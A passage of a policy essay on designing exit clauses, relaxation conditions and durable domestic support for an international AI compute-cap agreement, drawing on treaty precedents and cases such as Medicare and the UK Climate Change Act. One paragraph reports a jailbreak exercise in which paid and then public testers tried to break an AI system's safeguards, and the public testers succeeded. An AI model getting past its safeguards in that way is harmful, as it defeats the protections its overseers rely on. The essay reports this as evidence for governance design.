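The default rules for leaving a treaty come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it, but the United States signed it and never ratified it, though the US government treats many of its rules as binding custom. Under Article 54, a country can leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other members agree. Under Article 56, a country can leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

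Article 62 also lets a country withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. The old circumstances must have been an essential reason for joining, and the change must radically transform what the country still has to do. Finke thinks the most likely trigger in an AI agreement would be an outside country gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But the article covers only changes that the members did not foresee, and any competent negotiator would foresee that one. Legal scholars disagree about whether the article works in practice (Huysmans and Crombez 2016, *Exit Clauses*). In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to leave a dam project on the Danube, partly because new environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. A government that cited rapid AI progress would probably fail too.

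Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one side of a two-country treaty end or suspend it after a serious breach by the other. The injured country must first announce what it plans to do and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. Late in a long pause, a country that was cheating could finish its work before the three months were up, so an AI agreement would need a faster rule.

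A treaty with no lawful exit can still lose members. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, cites Indonesia, which left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause. Indonesia soon returned, and both sides agreed to treat its absence as a temporary halt in participation. The members of an AI pause couldn't resolve an absence so easily, because the returning country would keep any models it had trained while away.

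### Exit clauses in eight treaties

| Treaty and article | Term | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Unusual feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922, Article XXIII | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | None needed | Two years | One member's notice ended the treaty for all five |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968, Article X | 25 years, then a conference to extend it; indefinite since 1995 | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests | Three months | The leaver must explain itself to the UN Security Council |
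| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972, Article XV | Unlimited | Same as the NPT | Six months | The leaver must explain itself to the other side |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972, Article XIII | Unlimited | Same as the NPT | Three months | The leaver must explain itself to the Security Council |
| START, 1991, Article XVII | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Same as the NPT | Six months | A replacement treaty would end it early |
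| Landmine convention, 1997, Article 20 | Unlimited | Any, with a full explanation | Six months | A country at war when its notice runs out must wait for the war to end |
| New START, 2010, Article XIV | 10 years, plus an extension of up to five | Same as the NPT | Three months | A replacement treaty would end it early |
| Paris Agreement, 2015, Article 28 | No end date | None needed | One year, and no notice in the first three years | Leaving the climate convention also ends membership |

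Finke's appendix gives six months for the NPT, but Article X sets three.

The phrase about extraordinary events excludes very little because, as Helfer explains, arms control treaties let the withdrawing government judge whether such events exist. The United States used the wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and North Korea used it to leave the NPT. In practice, the withdrawing government has to justify itself in public, which matters only if it cares what others think of its reasons.

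The landmine convention is stricter on paper. Under Article 20, a country's withdrawal can't take effect while it is in an armed conflict, which is when a government most wants a forbidden weapon. Ukraine was already at war when it decided it needed mines again. In 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, a step that Article 20 doesn't provide for. An AI agreement with the same rule would prevent a lawful exit during a war over Taiwan, for instance, and would probably lead governments to announce similar suspensions.

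The Vienna Convention lets a country revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. In 2003, North Korea claimed that it had to give only one more day of notice, counting the time from a notice it had suspended earlier. A drafter can prevent this with one sentence requiring the full notice period to start again with any new notice.

The NPT has a clever rule on duration. Its members agreed to meet after 25 years and decide, by majority, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The text gave them no option to end it. In 1995 they chose to continue it indefinitely, so a government that was tired of the treaty had to withdraw on its own rather than let it expire.

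### How often governments leave

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70% of a sample of international agreements had withdrawal clauses. Escape clauses, which let a member break a rule temporarily without leaving, appeared in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or time limit.

Governments don't often use their right to withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about 5 for every 100. Even so, withdrawals after 1975 averaged one every ten days. They were concentrated in a few agreements, since only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, had lost a member. The share was highest, at 14%, for treaties from the first five years after the war, but those treaties had also had the most time to lose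 members.

Many of these exits were administrative, such as a government leaving an old convention because it had joined the replacement. A narrower count from United Nations records for 1945 to 2010 gives 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications, or fewer than 1 exit per 100 ratifications. Neither figure is a good base rate for an AI pause, because most treaties require little of their members and typically cover subjects like shipping documents or labor standards, which presidential candidates rarely campaign against.

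The counts also leave out threats to withdraw. Governments sometimes announce an exit to win better terms, and Helfer gives several American examples. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984 and returned in 2003 after the agency addressed American complaints. It also once gave notice that it would leave a treaty on airline liability, then withdrew the notice when it got the changes it wanted. In an AI agreement between two powers, either could threaten to leave unless the other accepted a higher compute cap. The agreement might then remain in force for decades while its limit rose after every threat.

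### Easy exit brings countries in and lets them go

Helfer describes the drafter's central problem as a trade-off between getting governments to join a treaty and getting them to stay. An easy exit insures governments against things going badly, so they will sign more treaties and accept deeper commitments. But once the treaty is in force, it also makes it easier for them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Other members hold back as a result, since few will invest heavily in an arrangement that a partner may quit next year. Very strict exit rules can prevent an agreement altogether, or lead governments that can't leave lawfully to break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome.

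Some invented numbers show how the two effects combine. Suppose that with no notice period and no penalty for leaving, the United States and China have a 60% chance of signing a pause, and a signed pause has a 25% chance of lasting eleven years. The chance of a lasting pause is then 15%. If a year's notice and some trade losses lowered the chance of signing to 45% but raised the chance of lasting to 45%, the chance of a lasting pause would be about 20%. If a country that left had to give up all its AI chips, the chances of signing and lasting might be 10% and 80%, for a combined chance of 8%. Moderate exit terms do best in this example, but different guesses could easily favor either extreme.

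The trade-off may be less severe than it looks, because a long notice period also binds the other side. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental treaties and found that countries were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few treaties had them. They explain this by members' worry that others will take the benefits and then leave. Washington and Beijing would certainly have that worry about an AI pause, so if they are right, both governments might find a year's notice reassuring. However, the finding comes from treaties that cost much less than an AI pause would, and it concerns signing, which is easier than ratifying.

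Countries also preferred the kinds of exit clause they had signed before. The United States and China both belong to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, so their lawyers might first propose the clause those treaties share, which lets a member withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events. But Peacock and colleagues expect habit to matter most when little is at stake, and negotiators of an AI agreement would have good reason to consider the clause more carefully.

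An escape clause lets a government break a rule temporarily without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argued that trade agreements last longer if a government under sudden pressure at home can do this and accept a penalty, such as retaliation. The penalty has to be large enough to deter routine use but not so large that the government leaves instead. Suppose an exemption is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 8 in a bad one, and harms its partner by 5. If the penalty is 1, the government takes the exemption every year. If it is 5, the government takes the exemption only in bad years, and the penalty fully compensates the partner. If it is 10, the government never takes the exemption and may leave the agreement in a bad year.

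Escape clauses suit trade agreements better than AI agreements because a country can lift a tariff but can't undo a forbidden training run. In an AI agreement, an escape clause could safely cover reversible measures, such as a delayed inspection or a temporary increase in the number of chips serving customers. It shouldn't cover the training limit itself.

### Seven conditions for loosening the limits

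A government has less reason to leave if the agreement contains a relaxation condition, an agreed test that, once met, loosens or ends the restraint. None of the treaties Finke surveys has a test for when its purpose has been achieved. He assumes a compute cap signed by the NATO countries and China, and asks what should trigger an increase in the cap.

He judges each condition by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the test tracks the real danger, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy only its wording. Verifiability is whether everyone can agree that the test has been met. Sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if its own assessment changes. Precedent is whether similar terms have worked before. He ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If governments feared AI more, he would put even more weight on accuracy.

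| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the agreement continues until all members end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Any member may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Enough progress in safety research and public preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
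| A new body writes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents for some period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Governments create a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Progress in preparedness does best on the criterion that matters most, but nobody knows how to define it in an agreement. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years would be much higher without the agreement. Governments might resent giving the council that decision, and could disagree with it about which dangers count. He also considers setting a list of specific problems, like mathematicians' lists of famous unsolved ones. One example is building an AI system with a mathematical proof that it can't produce certain harmful output.

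A practical test could be easier to run and still mislead. In an experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break through an AI system's safeguards. No tester found a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, though many got harmful answers to some. When anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had made the first result the condition for raising a compute cap, they would have raised it a little too soon.

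Counting incidents is a simple way to decide when to lift a cap. One tracker that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious people. But a year with few incidents under a cap is weak evidence about what more powerful models would do without one, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could deliberately cause an incident. If the cap ended only when a global AI project was set up, any country whose membership was essential could keep the cap in force by refusing to join. Nobody can fake the end of a fixed time limit, but companies that expected no renewal would spend the last year preparing to race.

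### Five years plus two

Finke therefore recommends a mixture. The agreement would run for five years, and its members would set up an organization at the start to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and every member would have to accept them. If the members hadn't agreed after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end. At any point in the agreement, a member could respond to extraordinary events by leaving with four months' notice.

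Finke borrows the two stages from the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention, signed in 1985, mostly committed its members to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI moves much faster than ozone loss, he would set the limits first and leave only the question of loosening them for later. That seems right, because five years under a cap would show how much safety research can achieve with weaker models, which nobody can know when signing.

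A fixed-term agreement is weak because it ends if its members do nothing. Suppose that in year five each of two governments independently has a 60% chance of firmly wanting to keep the cap, a 30% chance of not caring enough to act and a 10% chance of wanting to end it. An agreement that ends unless both renew it has a 36% chance of surviving (0.6 × 0.6). With the same preferences, an agreement that continues until one of them leaves has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9).

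New START ended this way. The treaty allowed no second extension, and the two governments signed no new agreement before it expired, although both had sounded willing to keep its limits. Finke's cap could lapse the same way after seven years. A better rule would copy the NPT and let members choose only how to continue, with the current cap staying in place if they couldn't agree. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms and might never commit to more than five years.

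### Four months' notice

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data center for them. He wants members to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. He assumes that a training run at the cap needs about one large American data center. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale center takes 12 months, and the fastest completed so far took around four. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the cap when the building was finished.

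Finke places his four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements analyzed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of them require longer notice. Peacock and colleagues report that agreements their members are tempted to break usually have longer notice periods. Members would be more tempted to break an AI cap than almost any other treaty, which is a reason to require more than four months. Arms control treaties are closer to Finke's figure, with notice periods of three to six months.

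The derivation also becomes less reliable as conditions change. If the members noticed the construction a month late, they would be a month behind. If builders could finish in two months, a member would still have two months of notice left when the outsider began training. Finke acknowledges that construction may speed up, and that notice would matter less if the members could track chips everywhere.

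The size of the cap matters even more. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, costing roughly $31 million at the price they cite, could finish a run of that size in about two weeks, and nobody would have to build a large facility to house them. By Finke's reasoning, the right notice period under such a cap would be close to zero.

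The notice period also protects the members who stay, and Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much. In its main example, cooperation fails once a country that is behind could catch up in less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. A country that leaves openly must still obey the limits during its notice period, so four months' notice gives its rival four extra months. By the model's equations, catch-up time plus notice stays above 6.89 months until about month 40 of the pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the total would begin at 8.4 months.

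This check makes the clause look slightly better than it is. Gan's threshold concerns secret cheating, but a government that has given notice can use the waiting time to hire researchers, buy chips and prepare its data, so it would move faster after withdrawing. Twelve months' notice alone would give the rival enough time at any point in the pause, but it would also bind members for a year if the threat came from outside the agreement.

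A single notice period can't serve both purposes well, and the naval treaties of the 1930s suggest a way to separate them. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, a member that felt threatened by an outsider's new warships could announce how much it needed to add to its own fleet, and the other members could then add ships in proportion. A second London treaty in 1936 had a similar rule. In 1938, Japan, which had not joined, refused to say whether it was building battleships above 35,000 tons. The United States, Britain and France then raised their own limit to 45,000 tons without having to leave the treaty.

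An AI agreement could raise its members' common cap by a fixed step if inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was building a data center able to exceed it. Ordinary withdrawal could then require a year's notice. A member that wanted a looser cap might exaggerate the outside threat, so the evidence would need to convince at least one government that didn't want a looser cap.

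Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and on the disputes over exits from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But the Washington treaty did allow withdrawal, though not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for leaving at the earliest date. The treaty is better evidence for a long initial period without exit than for having no withdrawal clause.

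### Exit terms in the Scher draft

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be much harder to leave. It has no end date, and review conferences meet every three years. Its Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China as members, must agree unanimously to any amendment, so neither can weaken the treaty alone. A country may leave after extraordinary events, as in the NPT, but must give 12 months' notice.

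During those 12 months, the withdrawing country must help the others confirm that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to places the Council approves, or permanently disable them. After it leaves, it remains subject to what the draft calls protective actions, which start with sanctions and can extend to sabotaging or bombing data centers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no real precedent for such conditions on withdrawal.

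The draft addresses the risk that a country might join to get access to chips, build up its own supply and then leave. It treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, because a factory produces chips for many years and a chip is useful for only a few. It also lets the Council limit how many AI chips members make each year, so that no country leaves with a stockpile.

These terms could work against a medium-sized country that imports its chips, but it's hard to see them working against the United States or China. If either withdrew, the other would be the only founding member left to supervise the removal of the withdrawing country's chips. An American president who wanted to leave would do so to use the country's data centers, and would ignore an order to disable them. China would then have to accept this or attack a nuclear power.

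The draft concedes that sanctions failed to stop North Korea and suggests some stronger measures. Each side could install switches that let the other permanently shut down its chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Members could also put important data centers in other countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. Plan A relies on similar arrangements, but the draft leaves them out of its own approach, which it describes as minimal deterrence.

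The harsh exit terms would mostly affect who joins. Governments would know before signing that leaving lawfully meant giving up their AI industries, so those with doubts would stay out. A government that developed doubts after joining would be more likely to cheat or weaken enforcement than to give notice of withdrawal.

### Who could make leaving expensive for a great power

Under the keeping condition, a successor who doubts the danger will stay in the agreement only if the consequences of leaving are serious enough. Negotiators could make them more serious in several ways, but each requires someone to impose the consequences.

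| Measure | What the leaver loses | Who must act | Effect on the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on selling it AI chips and chip-making machines | New computing power | Mainly the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the other great power | Serious for China while it needs foreign machines; weak for the United States |
| Tariffs and limits on critical materials | Exports and factory supplies | The other great power | Serious for both, and costly to whoever imposes them |
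| An end to shared AI services | Medical, teaching and research tools | The members that run them | Weak, since both could build their own |
| Chip licenses that the other side must renew | The use of its data centers | The other side, by doing nothing | Potentially the largest, if both accepted the licenses |
| A vote in the legislature before leaving | Time and political capital | Its own lawmakers and courts | Some effect in the United States, little in China |

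The United States and China are better placed than anyone else to punish each other. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, chips and weapons. Three weeks later Washington agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that had extended its export blacklist to thousands of foreign subsidiaries, and China suspended its controls. A similar threat, written into an AI agreement, could make a president hesitate to withdraw. But either government could also use such controls in disputes over Taiwan or tariffs, and a government already subject to them for other reasons would have less to lose by leaving the agreement.

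Unlike the other measures, licensed chips would automatically penalize a country that left the agreement. The chips would lock when their licenses expired, unless the other side chose to renew them. Most penalties work only if a government is willing to impose them, perhaps on an ally and during a crisis. However, neither country's armed forces would want a rival to hold the licenses, and a country that left would start replacing the locked chips at once, so the penalty would last only until it had replaced them.

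Shared benefits discourage withdrawal best when the members deliver them as a service. If a country receives AI medical advice from data centers run by other members, those members can cut it off when the country leaves, whereas a country that has been given a copy of the model keeps it.

China may also resist high exit costs because it expects its position to improve. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) examines the concessions that states make to reach agreement with a rising power. If Beijing accepted terms from a weaker position in 2029, it might reasonably want the freedom to renegotiate them in 2036. Washington would have to offer something in exchange for that freedom, such as a higher Chinese share of permitted computing power. The same article finds that agreements among many countries are more likely to have low exit costs than those between two. Washington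 and Beijing could therefore accept heavy penalties for withdrawal between themselves and offer other countries easier terms.

Requiring legislative approval for withdrawal has a mixed record. In 2017 a South African court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval to leave the International Criminal Court. The government took back its notice, and the country is still a member. That year Britain's Supreme Court also required an act of Parliament before the government could give notice to leave the European Union, and Parliament passed one within two months.

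American presidents have withdrawn from treaties without congressional approval for decades, and *Rejoining Treaties* concludes that this practice supports their power to do so. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979, with several justices calling it a political question. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that presidents have since ended dozens of treaties. Congress tried a mild restriction in 2019, requiring 120 days' warning before any notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation planes over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice the following May without waiting the 120 days.

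A 2018 Justice Department memo defends the president's power to end a treaty "in accordance with its terms", so the wording of an exit clause still matters. If an AI agreement barred members from leaving in its first five years, a president who left in the second year would be breaking the treaty, and the memo's argument would not cover that. Courts might again refuse to hear the case, but opponents in Congress and foreign governments would have a clear violation to object to, and the other members could lawfully retaliate.

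## Ways to bind later governments

American presidents can usually leave an agreement without asking Congress, so a commitment that has to outlast several of them needs people at home who would lose something if it ended. A government can try to design a rule so that some people have that stake in keeping it. It can also use legal and technical measures that make the rule slower or harder to undo.

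### Policies that create their own defenders

Policy feedback is the way a policy creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes two mechanisms. Policies give people resources and incentives, such as a pension worth organizing to protect. They also give people information and cues about how to see the world. For example, workers who have paid into a pension fund come to think of the pension as something they earned.

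Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, is the standard example of a policy that lasted. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilize to protect their new benefits. He was right, and the program has been politically secure ever since. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to protect people against very large medical bills and paid for this with a charge on better-off older people, many of whom already had similar private insurance. They were furious, and Congress repealed the expansion the following year.

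AI restraint is harder to sustain than either, because its main benefit is preventing a disaster, which gives people nothing tangible. Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, studied reforms more like this, which Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes as made for the general public, often against powerful interests and with no strong group behind them. Patashnik found that the reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangement of agencies and interests.

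Airline deregulation in the United States was hard to reverse. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then ended most of these controls, and it closed the board in 1985. By then airlines had rebuilt their routes around large hubs and new companies had entered the market, so few companies wanted the old system back, and no agency was left to restore it. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, left in place the congressional committees and lobbyists who had written the old tax breaks, and the breaks gradually returned.

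Patashnik said on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that durable policies get consumers or firms to make investments that are hard to reverse. He also named thinly spread benefits combined with concentrated losses as a warning sign, and a compute cap would have both. He said new federal programs have a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of their first decade. At 4.5% a year, a program has about a 63% chance of getting through ten years intact, and most programs have weaker opponents than a cap would.

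Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, tried to turn this research into advice for climate policy. They compare a government to a smoker who pays someone on Monday to hide the cigarettes on Thursday, knowing that the craving will return. They advise policy designers to ask what would make a policy immediately hard to reverse, what would deepen support among the people it already covers, and what would extend it to more people. Immediate difficulty of reversal is, in their view, useful but not essential, since it only gives the other two time to work.

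They are skeptical of big policies that demand immediate change from everyone. Such policies usually fail to pass, and when they do pass, either the shock undermines compliance or the next government reverses them. Small steps that build on each other are safer. Plan A starts with a very large step, a stop to all new training in its first year. A gradual version might require reporting first, then outside audits, then licenses and finally a cap. Each step would create staff and businesses that support the next.

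But Levin and colleagues add that gradual change has to work before time runs out. If superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, as Plan A assumes, a government that started in 2029 would not have time for four steps. Governments that prefer the gradual route therefore have reason to start now.

### Seven devices and how a later majority undoes them

An ordinary **statute** is hard to repeal mainly because of the Senate's 60-vote custom, which doesn't apply to budget laws. Repealing a restraint that works through taxes, fees or spending could therefore take only 51 Senate votes, while repealing a licensing rule with little effect on the budget would still take 60.

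**Independent regulators** take decisions away from politicians who face elections. The Bank of England has set British interest rates since 1997, and no government has taken the power back, although any parliamentary majority could. Investors trust the arrangement, which makes it cheaper for governments of either party to borrow. In 2010 the US Congress tried something similar with health spending, creating a board to hold down Medicare's costs. The board's cuts would have taken effect unless Congress found equal savings elsewhere. Both parties disliked it, no president ever appointed a member, and Congress abolished it in 2018. Presidents can also target a regulator's members, as Trump did in 2025 when he dismissed members of several commissions whom Congress had let presidents remove only for misconduct or neglect.

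A **target with outside advisers** gives opponents of backsliding a number to cite. Its strength depends on what happens when a government misses it. A 2015 British law requires the government to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. If the government misses the target, a minister only has to explain why to Parliament. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and later announced a further cut to 0.3%, without having to repeal the law.

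**Automatic triggers** change a rule on a set date or after a set event, without a new decision. They work badly when they hurt an organized group on a date it knows in advance. A 1997 formula was supposed to cut Medicare's payments to doctors whenever spending grew too fast. Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and 2014 to put off the cuts, then scrapped the formula in 2015. A trigger might work better for AI if each change were small. For example, a compute cap could fall by a fixed percentage every month to offset better training methods, so companies would never face a single alarming deadline.

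With **state laws as a floor**, a federal rule sets a minimum and lets states go further, so the state laws remain if Congress repeals the federal rule. Since 1967 federal law has let California apply for permission to set stricter limits on car pollution, and other states can copy them. But in 2025 Congress canceled the permission for California's electric car rule by simple majorities, and California sued. A state would also struggle to enforce a compute cap, since a company could train its models in another state and sell them everywhere.

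**Payments to citizens** give many people a reason to oppose repeal. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. The governor still halved the 2016 dividend after oil prices fell, and legislators have argued over the amount every year since. People also defend the payment more than the policy that funds it. Australia, for example, repealed its carbon price but kept the tax cuts it had funded. An AI dividend like Plan A's would protect a compute cap better if the money came only from permit sales and ended with the cap.

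The last device is a **technical limit built into chips**. Barnett suggests that new AI chips should work only if they can prove their location, through a mechanism nobody can switch off. Patell and Guest describe more ambitious hardware that would stop chips from producing AI with certain abilities, but the technology might take several years to develop. They mention the coded locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Those locks can stop a rogue officer but not the government that holds the codes. A domestically controlled chip lock would have the same weakness, because a new president could order the manufacturer to release the key or sell chips without locks.

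Location checks on chips might outlast a pause because they have other uses. Barnett notes that governments need largely the same monitoring to steer or slow AI as to halt it, and location checks would also help catch chip smugglers. A president who ended a pause might therefore keep them, and the equipment would then be in place for a later president who wanted another pause.

### The British Climate Change Act

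The Climate Change Act combines a target, outside advisers and a duty that courts will enforce. According to Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025), the law originally set a target of cutting Britain's emissions by 80% from 1990 levels by 2050. The government must also set a limit for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, 12 years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the limits and reports every year on progress. Ministers must respond to its reports but can reject its advice, and the law lets them choose the policies.

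In October 2008, 465 members of Parliament voted for the bill, including 131 Conservatives. Only five Conservatives opposed it. This agreement came from party competition. Two campaigners at Friends of the Earth drafted the first version, and backbenchers from the three main parties introduced it in 2005. The Labour government resisted. Then the new Conservative leader, David Cameron, who wanted to improve his party's image, published his own bill, and Labour gave in rather than be the only major party against the idea.

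The act lasted through the change from Labour to Conservative-led governments in 2010 and back again in 2024. In 2019 a Conservative government strengthened the 2050 target to net zero, which requires the country to remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. The act also constrained ministers who wanted to do less. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting the 2033–37 carbon budget was unlawful because it didn't show in enough detail how the target would be met. In May 2024 the court rejected the replacement too. The court could make ministers write a better plan but couldn't make them carry it out.

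Bob Ward of the London School of Economics noted that on 2 October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, pledged to repeal the act if her party won the next election, due by August 2029. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argued that the act forces ministers into policies that raise energy bills and drive industry abroad. Carbon Brief calls this incorrect because the act prescribes no policies. Carbon Brief is right about the text, but a government whose plan fails in court has to find new policies, so the complaint has some basis.

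Former prime minister Theresa May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" (Wingate, 2025, *Badenoch defends vow to ditch climate law branded 'catastrophic mistake' by May*), and business groups warned that it would undermine investment (Murray, *'A terrible decision for business'*). Feedback theory predicts that the law would gain defenders like these, but the party ignored them. The party also changed its position quickly. Claire Coutinho mocked the act at the 2025 party conference, but 18 months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of the government's "unwavering commitment" to its targets.

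Parliament approved the next carbon budget on 24 June 2026 by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives who took part voted against it, as did all six members of Reform UK, a party to their right. In September the Conservative Andrew Bowie sought leave to introduce a bill to repeal the act, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Bills from individual members rarely pass without the government's help, so the act is probably safe until the election. After that, a simple majority could repeal it in a few months.

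The act has lasted seventeen years, longer than Plan A needs, but this seems to be mostly because both main parties wanted it, or at least didn't want to be seen opposing it. Its legal duties were useful when a government broadly accepted the goal but did too little to reach it. They offer no protection against a majority that rejects the goal.

### The American clean-energy tax credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was a much more deliberate attempt to use policy feedback. It subsidized clean technology instead of charging for pollution, with tax credits for people who bought electric cars or solar panels and for companies that built wind farms and battery factories. Its supporters hoped the money would create jobs that Republicans would protect. By several counts, roughly four-fifths of the factory investment companies announced afterward went to Republican-held districts,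 although no Republican in Congress had voted for the law.

The plan seemed to be working in March 2025, when 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their leaders to keep the credits. But in July almost all of them voted for a budget law that cut the credits back, and only two House Republicans voted against it. The $7,500 credit for new electric cars ended that September. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year or be finished by the end of 2027. The cuts would save roughly $500 billion over ten years, which Republicans wanted to help pay for lower taxes.

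Defenders of the credits won some concessions. The final version gave wind and solar developers more than the 60 days to start construction that an earlier House version would have allowed. Nuclear power, geothermal power and battery storage kept their credits into the 2030s, as did carbon capture, which oil companies support. Organized businesses could change the details, but they couldn't stop a party whose president had campaigned against the whole policy.

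The credits were vulnerable for several reasons, and it's hard to say which mattered most. They were less than three years old, and many of the factories were still under construction and employed few local voters. People who did get jobs probably thanked the company. Representatives risked a Trump-backed primary challenge if they defended the credits and risked annoying an employer if they voted to cut them. The law also failed Patashnik's test, because it left the oil and gas industry as strong as before. Congress had passed the credits through the budget process, so it needed only simple majorities to cut them.

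These cases show that the theory is too broad. Beneficiaries protect a policy when they would vote or spend money against their own party over it. Older Americans will do that for Medicare, but few people living near a half-built battery factory would.

*How long do policy changes matter*, a study of state referendums, casts doubt on whether policies usually last because they have defenders. It compares more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40% of the rejected ones. The study finds no evidence that the policies built up their own support. They lasted because people stopped paying attention to them. Policies that affected more people or drew more news coverage were somewhat less likely to persist.

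This is encouraging for dull rules such as reporting duties, but much less so for a pause on a technology as widely discussed as AI. A compute cap is unlikely to be obscure in its first years, though parts of it could be, such as the rules for how chips report their location, which few voters will ever have an opinion about.

### Who would defend AI restraint

| Group | What it gains from restraint | How far it would defend a compute cap |
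|---|---|---|
| Auditors and testing firms | Customers who are obliged to buy their services | Weakly, since a cap means fewer new models to test |
| Insurers | Fewer enormous claims, and standards that help them set prices | Weakly; testing and liability rules matter more to them |
| Developers that already comply | Protection from rivals that would skip the rules | Until they think they could win a race |
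| Firms that build products on existing models | Time before a new model makes their product pointless | Perhaps strongly, though many also want better models |
| Workers | Slower replacement of their jobs | Partly, since existing models can replace them too |

Most of these groups have a bigger stake in rules about testing and use than in a limit on training. Hollywood's writers, for example, won contract terms on how studios may use AI after their 2023 strike. They would surely fight to keep those terms, but the terms don't depend on how large the next model is. A government that wanted unions to defend a compute cap would have to connect the cap to workers' interests, for instance by putting protections for workers in the same law.

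The fourth group could be the most useful. Thousands of companies sell legal, medical or accounting software built on somebody else's model, and each new release could do the same work at no extra charge. A freeze would give them a stable model to build on. They are also spread over many more districts than the developers. Nobody has tested whether they would see a freeze as in their interest, and some would complain loudly about being stuck with an old model.

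Governments could enlarge the first two groups by requiring outside audits and liability insurance before they adopt any cap. An insurer that had spent five years pricing AI accidents would have its own data on the danger, which might persuade a skeptical president more than another letter from researchers. But insurers would need several years to gather that data, and the American credits suggest that even a few years of business investment may not protect a policy once a party has decided to end it.

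### Britain's choice of order

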